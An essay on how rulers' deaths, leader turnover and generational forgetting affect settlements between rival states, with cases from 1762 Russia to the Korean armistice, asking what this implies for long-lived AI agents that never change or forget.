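# How rulers' deaths, turnover and forgetting affect peace between rivals, and what changes for long-lived AI agents

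## The claim that rulers' deaths help rivals keep the peace

States that compete for land or influence often live for decades under settlements that neither side likes. One explanation is that rulers die or lose office, the generation that fought grows old, and successors can revise the terms or quietly drop a claim. Companies now build AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Such an agent might one day run indefinitely, keep the same goals and forget nothing. If peace among people depends partly on their mortality, the history of human rivals may be a poor guide to how two such agents would get on.

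The death of Empress Elizabeth of Russia in January 1762 led to peace between Russia and Prussia within four months. Russia had joined the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) on Austria's side, against King Frederick II of Prussia. Its troops held all of East Prussia and had occupied Berlin in 1760. Elizabeth died on 5 January, and the same day her nephew and heir, Peter III, sent an officer to tell Frederick that he wanted peace. According to *Russia and Prussia concluded the Treaty of Saint Petersburg*, from Russia's Presidential Library, Frederick expected to lose territory and told his envoy to concede East Prussia. Instead, Peter invited Frederick to draft the treaty himself. Under the text that the two sides signed on 5 May, Russia gave back all the Prussian land it held and received nothing in return.

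Peter reigned for 186 days. In July the imperial guards helped his wife overthrow him, and she took the throne as Catherine II. She dropped the alliance Peter had signed with Prussia, but she did not resume the war because, according to the Presidential Library, Russia needed a respite.

Schweizer and Leonard (1983) report in *Britain, Prussia, Russia and the Galitzin Letter* that most historians have agreed that only Elizabeth's death and Peter's accession saved Prussia from destruction. Their own notes complicate that view, because they show that the wish for peace in Russia was older than Peter's reign. The Russian chancellor, Mikhail Vorontsov, had argued for peace in front of Elizabeth in November 1760, and a diplomat at the court wrote in 1761 of the "great murmur" that war taxes were causing. A different heir might also have ended the war but kept East Prussia. Peter's aide Dmitry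 Volkov tried to write continued Russian control of the province into the treaty, but the Prussian envoy got round him by reading his own version to Peter over a private dinner.

The same succession nearly started a second war. Mansourov, a scholar of Russia at Johns Hopkins University, describes the episode in a 2026 article. Peter was Duke of Holstein as well as emperor, and Denmark had seized Schleswig from his family in 1720, eight years before his birth. In 1761, while still heir, he demanded 24 million silver rigsdaler for the lost taxes, about four times Denmark's national budget. As emperor he moved an army towards the Danish frontier and sent an ultimatum. Eight days later he lost his throne. Catherine recalled the troops, cancelled the orders against Denmark and offered to settle the dispute by exchanging territory.

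Historians disagree about why the attack never came. Mansourov gives four explanations: Russia lacked the money and supplies, Frederick restrained Peter, the coup prevented it, or Peter was bluffing. The war plan also helped cause the coup, since the guards rebelled two days after receiving orders to march on Denmark.

### Settlements, and why rivals sometimes fight anyway

A rivalrous settlement is an arrangement in which rivals who still want more stop fighting over something, for example by dividing it, sharing it or taking turns. Austria and Prussia had one over Silesia, a province Prussia took in the 1740s. Austria ceded it by treaty in 1742 and again in 1745, but still hoped to regain it in the Seven Years' War. Prussia kept Silesia when that war ended in 1763.

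The terms over Silesia survived seven years of war, so the terms of a settlement can be stable even when the peace is not. Terms can also change without a war, as when France sold the Louisiana territory to the United States in 1803. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell. A ruler's death can likewise upset the terms of a settlement while preserving the peace.

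Fearon's article is the standard account of why rivals can settle. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce. Suppose two states contest a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, even if it won. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. These splits make up the bargaining range.

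More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds or enjoys risk, A's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. With Fearon's own figure of 20 for each side's cost, the range widens to between 30 and 70.

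The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value. Fearon doubts that many leaders have, with Hitler as a possible exception. Finally, the prize must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

One reason wars still happen is private information. If both states are sure they would win, each values war at 90, and no division of 100 can satisfy them. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, since a state that looks formidable gets a better deal. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, give the example of a state with a winning battle plan. Revealing the plan might persuade the enemy to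 concede, but it would also ruin the plan.

A commitment problem is a different obstacle. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing holds it to the promise, so its rival may decide to fight before the balance shifts. Sometimes the distrust is of a particular ruler. Fearon argues in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe they could enforce any deal with Hitler. He sees the same conviction about Saddam Hussein before the Iraq war of 2003. In such cases, a change of ruler could remove an obstacle that rewording a treaty could not. Fearon also notes that long conflicts often do end in negotiated settlements, which is difficult for this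 kind of explanation to account for.

The last reason is that rivals treat some stakes as indivisible. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and Lake and Wan mention territory to which people attach religious or national meaning. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because rivals can compensate each other, draw lots or alternate. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But when a quarrel over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody thought of proposing that the two candidates take turns as king. Custom and domestic politics ruled that out more than the nature of the stake did. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that even an indivisible stake leaves the bargaining range intact, so the real obstacle is again commitment.

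### What changes when a ruler goes

People who discuss mortality and peace tend to treat four events as one: a ruler's death, turnover in office, a change of supporting coalition, and generational replacement. These events happen at different speeds and need not happen together.

Death is only one of the ways rulers leave office. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a data set of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The data set distinguishes natural death, regular exits such as electoral defeat and retirement, irregular exits such as coups and assassinations, and removal by a foreign state. Most leaders left in a regular manner. The median leader lasted 729 days, though about one in twenty stayed for more than 16 years.

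Leader turnover, the replacement of the person who decides for one side, includes all these exits. A leader can give up a title without giving up power. Rafael Trujillo gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 but continued to rule the country, so Goemans and colleagues do not count his departure. Turnover also carries a risk, because a new leader has reason to bluff about resolve. This incentive is the starting point of what *Same as the Old Boss?* calls the turnover trap.

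When a leader dies, the successor may rely on the same supporting coalition, the set of groups whose backing keeps a leader in office. Brett Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes helped to build a data set, CHISOLS, that marks the successions in which the new leader draws support mainly from different groups in society than the old one did. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, as McCaig (2016) explains in *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*.

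Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that foreign policy may shift when a new leader represents different interests, and that democratic institutions reduce the shift. Their statistics on alliances, sanctions and United Nations votes support both points. For trade, a new supporting coalition made change more likely in both democracies and non-democracies. Marius Mehrl expects a new leader to disrupt arms dealings with foreign suppliers most when the coalition also changes and power is highly concentrated. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) finds that rivalries are also much more likely to end after a change of coalition, and that a change of regime has a separate effect.

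Generational replacement is far slower. The people who lived through a conflict gradually die, and people who did not live through it take their place. This can happen under a single long-lived ruler, and a country can change rulers five times in a decade with little generational replacement. Forgetting often accompanies it, but not always, because parents and schools can pass grievances on.

Only some of these changes occurred in 1762. Elizabeth died and Peter fell to a coup, and each succession put a new person in charge. The people around the ruler also changed. Peter kept Elizabeth's chancellor and her ambassadors at the major courts but relied on relatives from Holstein in key military and political posts, and Catherine's government purged those relatives. Generational replacement played no part, since everything happened within about six months. The case therefore doesn't support the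 idea that forgetting brings peace, and Peter's quarrel with Denmark, which began before he was born, counts against it.

### What a grudge can be

A grudge is a past wrong that still shapes conduct, and sometimes it works as evidence. A ruler who broke the last treaty may well break the next, and even a calm rival who remembered the breach would infer this. The Allies' refusal to bargain with Hitler was a grudge of this kind.

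A grudge can also be a feeling of grievance. According to Mansourov, Peter III hated Denmark, as his father had, and wanted revenge for Danish kings' insults to his ancestors. Or a grudge can be a punishment that someone is still carrying out. For example, a state might close its ports to a rival for ten years after the rival breaks a treaty, to deter future breaches by anyone. Its government doesn't have to be angry, and may even believe that the rival has reformed.

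These grudges end in different ways. When a grudge rests on evidence about a ruler, the death that matters is the wrongdoer's, because the evidence loses much of its value once that ruler is gone. The political scientist Paul Huth, quoted by Goemans and colleagues, made a related point in 1997 when he suggested that reputations may matter less as new leaders take power. A felt grievance can wear off or end with the deaths of the people who were wronged, unless their heirs take it up, as Peter did. Punishment stops when its term runs out or the punisher calls it off, but forgetting too soon weakens the deterrent against another breach.

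### The argument in four premises

The claim about rulers' deaths, and its extension to AI, can now take a more exact form:

1. Settlements go out of date, or leave a grievance behind them.
2. The people who made a settlement often cannot revise it or let the matter go.
3. Death, turnover and forgetting remove that obstacle.
4. AI agents that last indefinitely, keep the same goals and forget nothing would lack these releases.

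The conclusion is that the human record overstates how well such agents' settlements would hold.

Settlements go out of date when the bargaining range moves. A division that suited both sides when their armies were equal can fall outside the range once one army outgrows the other. But a state can have a grievance even if the range never moves. In the example with a prize of 100, a state that holds 41 is better off than it would be at war, yet it can resent its share from the start and for as long as the settlement lasts.

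Those who made the settlement may find it hard to repair. A ruler who went to war for a whole province has trouble telling supporters to accept half of it, and the other side may refuse to trust that ruler with any new bargain. Pride and family feeling can also make compromise harder. When France and Austria urged a territorial exchange with Denmark in Elizabeth's last years, Peter refused even to discuss it. Catherine had been sympathetic to the idea before she took the throne, and as ruler she could offer the exchange.

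Some statistical evidence suggests that settlements bind persons more than states. Goemans and colleagues re-examined 122 crises from an existing collection of repeated disputes. An earlier settlement made a leader who reopened a dispute more inclined to comply or seek a compromise if that leader had also been involved in the previous round. New challengers disregarded the settlement. The researchers present this as a descriptive pattern, not a full analysis. It also complicates the hope that turnover brings peace, because a newcomer who is free to drop an old claim is also free to revive one.

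Whether lessons from human rivalries apply to AI agents depends on what the historical record contains. The average leader in the Archigos data held office for 1,523 days, a little over four years, so a state has about a dozen leaders in half a century. Fifty years of peace between two ordinary states therefore includes about two dozen changes of leader, each a chance for somebody to revise the terms or let a claim lapse. A reader of history who concludes that rivals can put up with a bad settlement for fifty years may be attributing to the settlement a peace that the successions preserved.

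The argument casts doubt on whether peace between agents that never change would be stable. The terms might last longer, because no successor would arrive with a reason to reopen them. But on this view, unrevised terms are dangerous because they drift further from what both sides would still prefer to a fight.

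## Obligations and blame that end with a ruler

A ruler's death can release a state from an obligation, such as a promise to send troops to an ally. It can also release the state from blame, when a rival has been refusing to trade or negotiate because of something the ruler did. European lawyers wrote rules about these obligations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Political scientists developed a formal theory of the blame much later.

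### Personal and real treaties

The lawyers sorted treaties into personal and real ones. A personal treaty binds the ruler who made it and lapses when that ruler dies or loses the throne. A real treaty, from the Latin *res* ("thing"), concerns the matter agreed on and binds the state whoever rules.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius set out the distinction in *The Interpretation of Treaties*, a chapter of his 1625 work on the law of war and peace. He counts every agreement with a republic as real, because the people who made it remain after their officials change. Such an agreement stays in force even if the republic becomes a monarchy. Grotius allows an exception for treaties made solely for the sake of a form of government, as when two states unite to protect their political systems.

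Treaties with kings are harder to classify. Naming a king in a treaty proves little, since the name may only identify the party. Grotius looks instead for a clause that makes the treaty perpetual, or that mentions the king's successors or the good of the kingdom. A fixed term of years also marks a treaty as real, because the term ends on the same date whether or not the king is alive.

If the text gives no such clue, Grotius goes by what the treaty does. He presumes that "favourable" treaties, which include all treaties of peace and commerce, are real, and that "odious" ones, such as those that burden one side more than the other, are personal. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defended this presumption in the 1750s. He thought nobody should suppose that a prince meant to burden his kingdom for ever, and that an ally who wanted that should have put it in writing. He added that circumstances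 change, so a burden that is light today may become unbearable. This is close to the first premise of the argument about mortality, that settlements go out of date.

The lawyers therefore let one-sided agreements lapse when a ruler died, but they did not want a death to undo a peace settlement. In 1762 Catherine II dropped Peter III's alliance with Prussia but kept his peace, which is consistent with this distinction, whether or not she had it in mind.

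Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, argued that a king's treaties do not bind his successors, because an oath binds only the person who swears it. Grotius replied that the king's promise binds his heirs and the oath only adds solemnity. But in Grotius's own examples, heirs often disagreed. Several peoples of ancient Italy abandoned their treaties with Rome when the Roman king who had made them died. Philip of Macedon's son refused to continue a treaty with Rome that Grotius thought was binding on successors, and the refusal led to war.

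Vattel noted that new rulers commonly confirmed even real treaties, which bind a state after the ruler who made them dies. He advised them to do so because people respect a promise they made themselves more than one they inherited. This fits the crises in which Goemans and colleagues found new leaders disregarding earlier settlements.

### The French crown and the valleys of Andorra

The English claim to the French throne outlasted the rulers who held it. Charles IV of France died in 1328 without a son. His nearest male relative was his sister Isabella's son, Edward III of England, but the French preferred a cousin descended through men only. Edward took the title of king of France in 1340, three years into what became the Hundred Years' War. He stopped using it after a peace in 1360 and took it up again when fighting resumed in 1369. His successors used it until 1801.

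The English claim to the French throne survived about twenty successions because it was hereditary. Each heir received it with the crown, and giving it up would have meant surrendering part of the inheritance. By the early sixteenth century the claim had no realistic prospect of success, yet the arms of France stayed in the royal coat of arms for nearly three hundred more years. England and France made peace repeatedly in that time without ending the use of the title.

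George III had been king for forty years, and had used the title of king of France throughout, when he dropped it, so no change of ruler prompted the decision. The union of Great Britain with Ireland on 1 January 1801 called for a new royal style and arms, and France had abolished its monarchy in 1792, which left no French king to dispute the title with. Turnover may have helped earlier, if later kings cared less about the claim than Edward III had, but England's defeat in 1453 would explain that just as well.

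Andorra's settlement, by contrast, was meant to outlast the rulers who made it, and it did. In 1278 the Bishop of Urgell and the Count of Foix, who had been quarrelling over these valleys in the Pyrenees, agreed to hold them jointly and collect tribute in alternate years. The count's share passed by inheritance to the kings of Navarre and then to the kings of France. French revolutionaries let it lapse in 1793, Napoleon restored it in 1806, and French presidents hold it now. The bishop's share stayed with the bishopric.

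Two offices shared Andorra, so no holder's death ended the arrangement. Its terms changed under a constitution adopted in 1993, which gave the Andorrans control of their own government and left the two co-princes with a largely ceremonial role. Andorra shows that rivals can make an arrangement that doesn't depend on any one person's life. But we can't conclude that two immortal lords would have kept to it, because every bishop and count died, and each successor could deal with the other lord without the previous holder's quarrels.

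### Punishing the leader and sparing the state

Governments often say their quarrel is with a leader, not a people, as Woodrow Wilson did of Germany in 1917 and Bill Clinton did of Yugoslavia in 1999. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), the political scientists McGillivray and Smith asked what would happen if governments acted on this distinction. Under leader-specific punishment, a state refuses to cooperate with another only while the leader who broke its trust remains in office.

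The starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the numerical example, each state gets 3 a year when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. States that meet only once will cheat, but states that meet every year can do better because each can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now.

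The harshest way to do this is the grim trigger, under which a state cooperates until someone cheats and then never cooperates again. A state that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Let δ be the value today of one unit received next year, so a more patient state has a higher δ. The later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the gain of 1 when δ is at least one half, so states with that much patience will not cheat.

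McGillivray and Smith then split each state into a leader, who chooses whether to cooperate, and citizens, who decide at the end of each year whether to keep the leader or choose a new one, which lowers their own payoff by *K*. The leader gets a private benefit *V* from each year in office. Leaders cooperate as long as neither of the two current leaders has ever cheated a cooperating partner. Once one of them has, cooperation stops. The citizens then replace the leader who cheated, and cooperation restarts.

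Citizens replace a leader who cheated because they get 3 every year from then on with a new leader, but only 2 if they keep the cheat. At δ = 0.9 the extra 1 a year is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so they will replace the leader if they lose less than 9 by doing so. In a democracy they can do this easily through an election. Removing a dictator may take a civil war, so citizens may prefer to live with the punishment.

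A leader whom citizens can easily remove has far more to lose by cheating than the state does. Cheating still brings in 1, but the leader loses every later year in office. McGillivray and Smith show that in this example such a leader cooperates whenever δ is at least 1/(1 + *V*), where *V* is the value of a year in office. If *V* is 10, the threshold falls from one half to one eleventh, so even very impatient leaders cooperate. If either leader is secure in office, the threshold goes back to one half.

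The citizens need not disapprove of cheating to remove a leader for it. If *K* is below 1, they gain when their leader cheats and they then remove the leader, but no leader will cheat on those terms. McGillivray and Smith consider whether citizens could promise to compensate the leader for the lost job. They reject the idea because citizens would have no reason to pay afterwards, and because foreign states that anticipated the scheme would stop cooperating. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, likewise argue that citizens should value punishment for its effect on leaders' behaviour, so the value they place on it may not match their opinion of the act being punished.

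A newcomer starts clean in this model because the strategy depends only on the two current leaders' records. The newcomer may be no more honest than the cheat was. This strategy is also only one way to play the game. Two states that were patient enough could just as consistently blame each other's nations forever. The model shows that a clean start need not invite cheating, but it doesn't show that states will offer one.

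The case of Jordan suggests that blame sometimes ends with the ruler who incurred it. King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, and the Gulf states cut their economic ties with Jordan for about eight years. Hussein died on 7 February 1999, and within two weeks the same states were offering his son Abdullah money and trade, although there was little sign of change in Jordan's policy. McGillivray and Smith conclude that the change of ruler, rather than a change of policy, restored relations. But the newspaper report they cite has a headline about neighbours easing Jordan's financial fears. The Gulf states may have been worried that Jordan would collapse, in which case they were mainly using the succession as an occasion to help, not forgiving Jordan because Hussein was gone.

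Where citizens cannot remove their leader, they suffer under a policy of leader-specific punishment. A Hoover Institution policy essay defends the policy but concedes that ordinary people in Iraq and Yugoslavia suffered the worst deprivation from American measures aimed at their rulers, which it attributes to poor implementation. The political scientist Robert Pape objects that foreign anger often raises an autocrat's standing at home. McGillivray and Smith answer that public displays of support may show that a leader is working harder to keep power. Either way, they say, the autocrat usually stays and the state remains an outcast.

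### When states misread each other

In the 2000 model, everyone can always see who has cheated, so nobody cheats, no leader is ever punished, and no new leader has anything to put right. But real governments misread each other. A customs backlog can look like an embargo, and under the grim trigger one such mistake would end cooperation permanently.

*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) adds this kind of noise. Leaders choose how far to cooperate along a scale, and each side sees only a noisy signal of the other's choice. Foreign states refuse to deal with a leader they have observed cheating, and citizens remove that leader if doing so would hurt them less than losing the cooperation. Leaders who are easy to replace can therefore commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. By this logic, citizens have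 a reason to remove even a leader they know to be innocent, because they care whether foreign states will deal with the next one.

*Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith 2008) develops the theory at book length. In one of its models, payoffs vary from year to year and leaders can leave office for reasons unconnected with foreign policy, such as death. An argument about mortality requires a model like this, in which successions happen whether or not citizens want them.

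### The test on trade

If the theory is right, a change of leader should repair bad relations and do little for good ones. It should also matter most where leaders are hard to remove, because leaders who are easy to remove rarely cheat, so their successors seldom have anything to repair.

*The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) tested how domestic institutions alter the effect of turnover. The book contains a fuller test, and its opening chapter, *We Have No Quarrel with the People*, summarises the results. McGillivray and Smith used the size of the coalition a leader needs as a measure of how easily citizens can remove that leader. A leader who depends on a few people can keep their loyalty with private favours, which they would risk losing if they deserted. A leader who depends on millions has to offer policies that benefit nearly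 everyone. A challenger would have to do the same, so supporters have less to lose by deserting.

McGillivray and Smith then looked at trade between pairs of states. Pairs in which both leaders needed a large coalition traded more than other pairs, and a change of leader in such states had no appreciable effect on trade. In states where leaders needed only a small coalition, a change of leader substantially reduced trade. But during periods of sour relations, which they identified by a collapse in the value of trade between two states, a change of leader in a small-coalition state greatly increased trade.

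In small-coalition states, a new leader tends to damage good relations and improve bad ones. Averaging over all successions could easily hide the improvement. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) provide more evidence of the damage in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*. They find that a change of leader in either the complaining state or the state complained about makes new disputes at the World Trade Organization more likely, and that turnover in autocracies raises the risk greatly.

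The boost in trade may come from a new coalition rather than from forgiveness. A new dictator often brings one in, and if its members want to export, trade will recover even if foreign governments have forgiven nothing. A collapse in trade can also have causes other than cheating, such as a recession. These explanations are hard to separate using trade figures alone.

Experiments avoid part of the problem, because no coalition changes and no exporter stands to gain. *We Have No Quarrel with the People* reports that when McGillivray and Smith had people play a prisoner's dilemma as representative leaders, a change of leader weakened the link between past play and what players did next. The same chapter reports a similar pattern in the bond market. In small-coalition states, a change of leader generally lowers government bond prices, but after a default it helps to raise them. Investors who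 lost money under one ruler are apparently more willing to trust the next.

Direct evidence that citizens punish leaders who cheat is scarcer. McGillivray and Smith suggest the example of John Major's government, whose support fell by about 15 percentage points after Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992, despite a strong economy. The example is weak because voters may have been punishing the government for a currency crisis. The theory predicts that good examples will be rare, since leaders who would lose their jobs by cheating don't cheat. This is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of examples can't count against the theory.

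### How long a punishment should last

Suppose two states cooperate until an accident makes one of them look like a cheat. Accidents happen at a rate *e* a year, so a spell of cooperation lasts 1/*e* years on average. The injured state then refuses to deal with the leader it blames, whose chance of being replaced is *h* a year, so the punishment lasts 1/*h* years on average. Cooperation resumes under the successor. Over a long period the share of time spent cooperating is

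(1/*e*) / (1/*e* + 1/*h*) = *h* / (*h* + *e*).

With *e* = 0.05 there is one accident for every twenty years of cooperation, and the share depends on how the punishment ends:

| How the punishment ends | Average length | Share of time cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Leader replaced at *h* = 0.25 | 4 years | 83% |
| Leader replaced at *h* = 0.05 | 20 years | 50% |
| Leader never leaves | No end | 0% in the long run |
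| Fixed term of four years | 4 years | 83% |
| Fixed term of two years | 2 years | 91% |

Despite the zero, a permanent leader may cooperate for the first twenty years or so, until an accident ends cooperation for ever.

A punishment fixed at four years works exactly as well as one that ends when the leader goes, if the leader lasts four more years on average, because only the average length of the punishment enters the formula. In this example, a ruler's death ends punishments that no written rule would end. States that already had such a rule would gain nothing more from a ruler's death, at least as far as accidents are concerned.

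A written rule can also set the length of a punishment better than a leader's lifespan can. With the payoffs used above and δ = 0.9, a leader who cheats gains 1 at once. A one-year punishment makes the leader lose 0.9, which is too little to deter cheating, but a two-year punishment raises the loss to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough. Accidents reduce the loss to about 1.5, because an honest leader will sometimes be punished anyway, but that is still enough. Two years is therefore the shortest punishment in whole years that works, and with it the states cooperate 91% of the time. A punishment that lasted until the leader died would match that length only by luck, since it would be short for an old leader and long for a forty-year-old dictator, whatever either of them did.

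The average tenure in the Archigos data, a little over four years, gives a share close to 83%. This is too high, because tenures are very uneven and long-serving leaders are in office for more of the accidents. If half of a state's leaders serve one year on average and the other half seven, the overall average is still four years, but the share falls to 77%. It would be much lower for a state under one ruler for several decades.

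A fixed term of punishment can replace what a ruler's death does for the injured side, but it does not make leaders fear dismissal. Under leader-specific punishment, citizens can end the penalty early by changing leader, and fear of being replaced deters impatient leaders from cheating. A fixed term gives citizens no such reason to replace a leader. If δ is 0.4, no punishment of the state will deter cheating, however long it lasts, but a removable leader who values office at 10 a year will still cooperate.

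For an AI agent that nobody ever replaces, *h* = 0. A fixed term would work as well for it as for a king, whether or not a new version of the agent inherits the old one's obligations. People can also add an expiry clause to the settlement itself.

### Leaders with little time left

Giving each new leader a clean start weakens the deterrent against cheating at the end of a leader's time in office. A leader who is certain to leave this year gains a payoff of 1 by cheating. The punishment would begin next year, but by then a successor will have started clean, so the leader who cheated loses nothing. Even a leader who cares deeply about the state's future has no reason to hold back, because leader-specific punishment does not carry over to the state under its next leader.

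The same difficulty affects any leader whose hold on office is weak. Suppose citizens have no say, and a leader has the same chance *s* of surviving each year in power. Next year's loss then counts for δ*s* instead of δ, and cheating stops being worthwhile only if δ*s* is at least one half. At δ = 0.9, this requires a survival chance of about 56% or more. A leader who expects four more years is comfortably above that, but one who is gravely ill or facing a coup may not be. Faster turnover therefore weakens punishments as well as shortening them, since cooperation would resume when the leader leaves.

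Vattel described two kings who promise to defend each other for life. One is attacked and his ally saves him, but the rescued king dies before he can return the favour. His successor owes the ally nothing except gratitude. Vattel thought this fair, since each king had taken a gamble. But an ally who expects the other king to die soon has good reason to send fewer troops.

Punishing the state for a fixed term would deter a departing leader only if that leader cares what happens to the country afterwards. Another remedy is to punish a group that outlasts the leader, such as a party. McGillivray and Smith leave open whether the responsible agent is an individual, a coalition cabinet, a party or a whole bureaucracy. If a party will be punished for a broken treaty, its members have good reason to object when a retiring prime minister wants to break one. But the next prime minister from that party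 would inherit the blame, much as a culpable leader's political heirs do, and relations with foreign states could not recover until the party lost power.

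## Why a successor can settle what a predecessor could not

A ruler who takes a country to war is held responsible for it at home. If supporters will punish a defeat, the ruler has reason to keep fighting long after the country would do better to settle. A successor whom nobody blames for the war can end it at less personal risk.

### Gambling on a losing war

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, counts a leader as culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Blame therefore passes to a party colleague who takes over during the war, but not to an opponent who wins an election.

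To see why culpable leaders fight on, suppose a war is going badly. If the leader settles now, the country loses 10. If the country fights on, it has a one-in-five chance of recovering and losing nothing, and a four-in-five chance of losing 20. The average loss from fighting on is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the country should settle.

The leader faces a different choice because supporters will remove a culpable leader after any defeat, whether the country has lost 10 or 20. Settling means losing office for certain, while fighting on leaves a one-in-five chance of keeping it. Soldiers and taxpayers bear the extra losses. Political scientists call fighting on for this reason "gambling for resurrection".

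Suppose a successor with no tie to the war takes over. Supporters mostly blame the predecessor, so the successor has an 80% chance of keeping office after a settlement. If the successor fights on and loses, supporters see the war as the successor's own, and that chance falls to 50%. Fighting on then gives a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% chance of keeping office, compared with 80% for settling.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that fighting on turns the war around, and assume that a leader who turns it around stays in office. Let *s* be the leader's chance of staying in office after settling now, and *t* the chance after a worse defeat later. A leader who cares only about office fights on when *q* + (1 − *q*)*t* is greater than *s*. For a culpable leader, *s* and *t* are both close to zero, so even a small *q* is enough.

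The gamble loses its appeal if a heavier defeat brings a heavier punishment, such as execution instead of retirement. Safe exile for leaders who quit has a similar effect, and the political scientist Krcmaric offers evidence that wars last longer without it. In 1998 Britain arrested the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet, the first time a foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes. Before then, leaders responsible for human rights abuses were as likely as others to go into exile, and their civil conflicts lasted no longer. Afterwards, these leaders went into exile less often and their civil conflicts lasted longer. Committing abuses is different from starting a war, but leaders responsible for either face the same choice between quitting and fighting on.

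Croco tested the theory on wars between states. The data set, described in *Understanding Leader Behavior*, covers 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. If each state started its war with one leader, about a hundred of these leaders took over during the fighting. Croco found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose, but not other leaders who lose. Culpable leaders were also more likely to get a favourable outcome.

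That last finding fits the idea that culpable leaders hold out for better terms. But leaders may also start the wars they expect to win and leave the ones that go badly to their successors. Croco's analysis reduces this problem by controlling for the balance of forces, the enemy's aims and whether the state joined the war voluntarily, though it can't control for what a leader privately knew at the start.

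*Peace at What Price?* (2015) extends the argument to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Croco regards George W. Bush's refusal to follow public opinion on Iraq as normal for a leader in his position, because giving up would have meant admitting defeat in a war he had chosen.

If Croco is right, a ruler's death helps to end a war only when it also breaks the political connection to whoever began it, because successors can inherit blame. When a ruler dies in office, the successor often comes from the same party, family or court, and so may be just as culpable. An election that removes the governing party breaks that connection more completely.

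### Stalin's death and the Korean armistice

The Korean War is the best-known case in which a ruler's death seems to have ended the fighting. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Joseph Stalin's approval, and China later sent troops to save the North from defeat by American-led United Nations forces. By the spring of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, and armistice talks began that July.

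Within a year the two sides had agreed on everything except prisoners. Barnes reports in *Ending the Korean War* that the UN Command held about 47,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners who said they would violently resist going home. President Harry Truman refused to force them, and the Communist negotiators insisted on the return of every prisoner.

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 19 March the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) decided that "it would be incorrect to continue the line" it had followed on the Korean War. It approved letters asking Mao Zedong and the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, to accept an American offer to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, then reopen the talks and propose that a neutral country take the prisoners who did not want to go home. According to the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov (1953), the reply accepting the exchange was dated 28 March. The Chinese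 premier, Zhou Enlai, made the wider proposal three days later, and the commanders signed an armistice on 27 July.

The final terms differed little from those on the table in July 1951. Stanley's book *Paths to Peace* puts battle deaths over the next two years at about 294,000. An acceptable division of Korea had apparently been available all that time, so something other than the terms was delaying peace.

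The historian Weathersby, in *The US, the USSR, and the Korean War*, argues that Stalin was much of the reason the war continued. Once the front was stable and American troops no longer threatened the Soviet border, the war suited him because it tied down American forces, drained American money, strained the Western alliance and let Soviet officers study American weapons. He urged his allies to be firm in the talks, although the North Koreans wanted to stop by early 1952 because of the bombing. Weathersby concludes that Stalin's death "freed the Communist side" to end the war.

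Stanley (2009), in *Ending the Korean War*, fits this into a general theory that wars can continue because leaders benefit from them, misread the evidence, or are kept from stopping by someone else. A change in the governing coalition, meaning the small group that decides foreign policy, can remove these obstacles to peace. In Stanley's account, Stalin benefited from the war and kept the Chinese, who depended on his aid, from leaving it.

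Stalin was not gambling for resurrection, because nobody in Moscow could punish him for a stalemate. His successors don't fit the theory of culpability either, because they settled even though they were as culpable as Stalin by Croco's definition. According to the *Minutes of Conversation between I.V. Stalin and Zhou Enlai* (1952), Georgy Malenkov, Molotov, Lavrenty Beria, Nikolai Bulganin and Anastas Mikoyan were all present in September 1952 when Stalin rejected a Mexican compromise on prisoners. Six months later, Malenkov signed the resolution that reversed the policy.

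The theory fits the United States better. Truman's disapproval rating had reached 66%, largely because of Korea, and he did not run again. Dwight Eisenhower belonged to the other party, had campaigned on ending the war and could accept a draw without admitting a mistake of his own.

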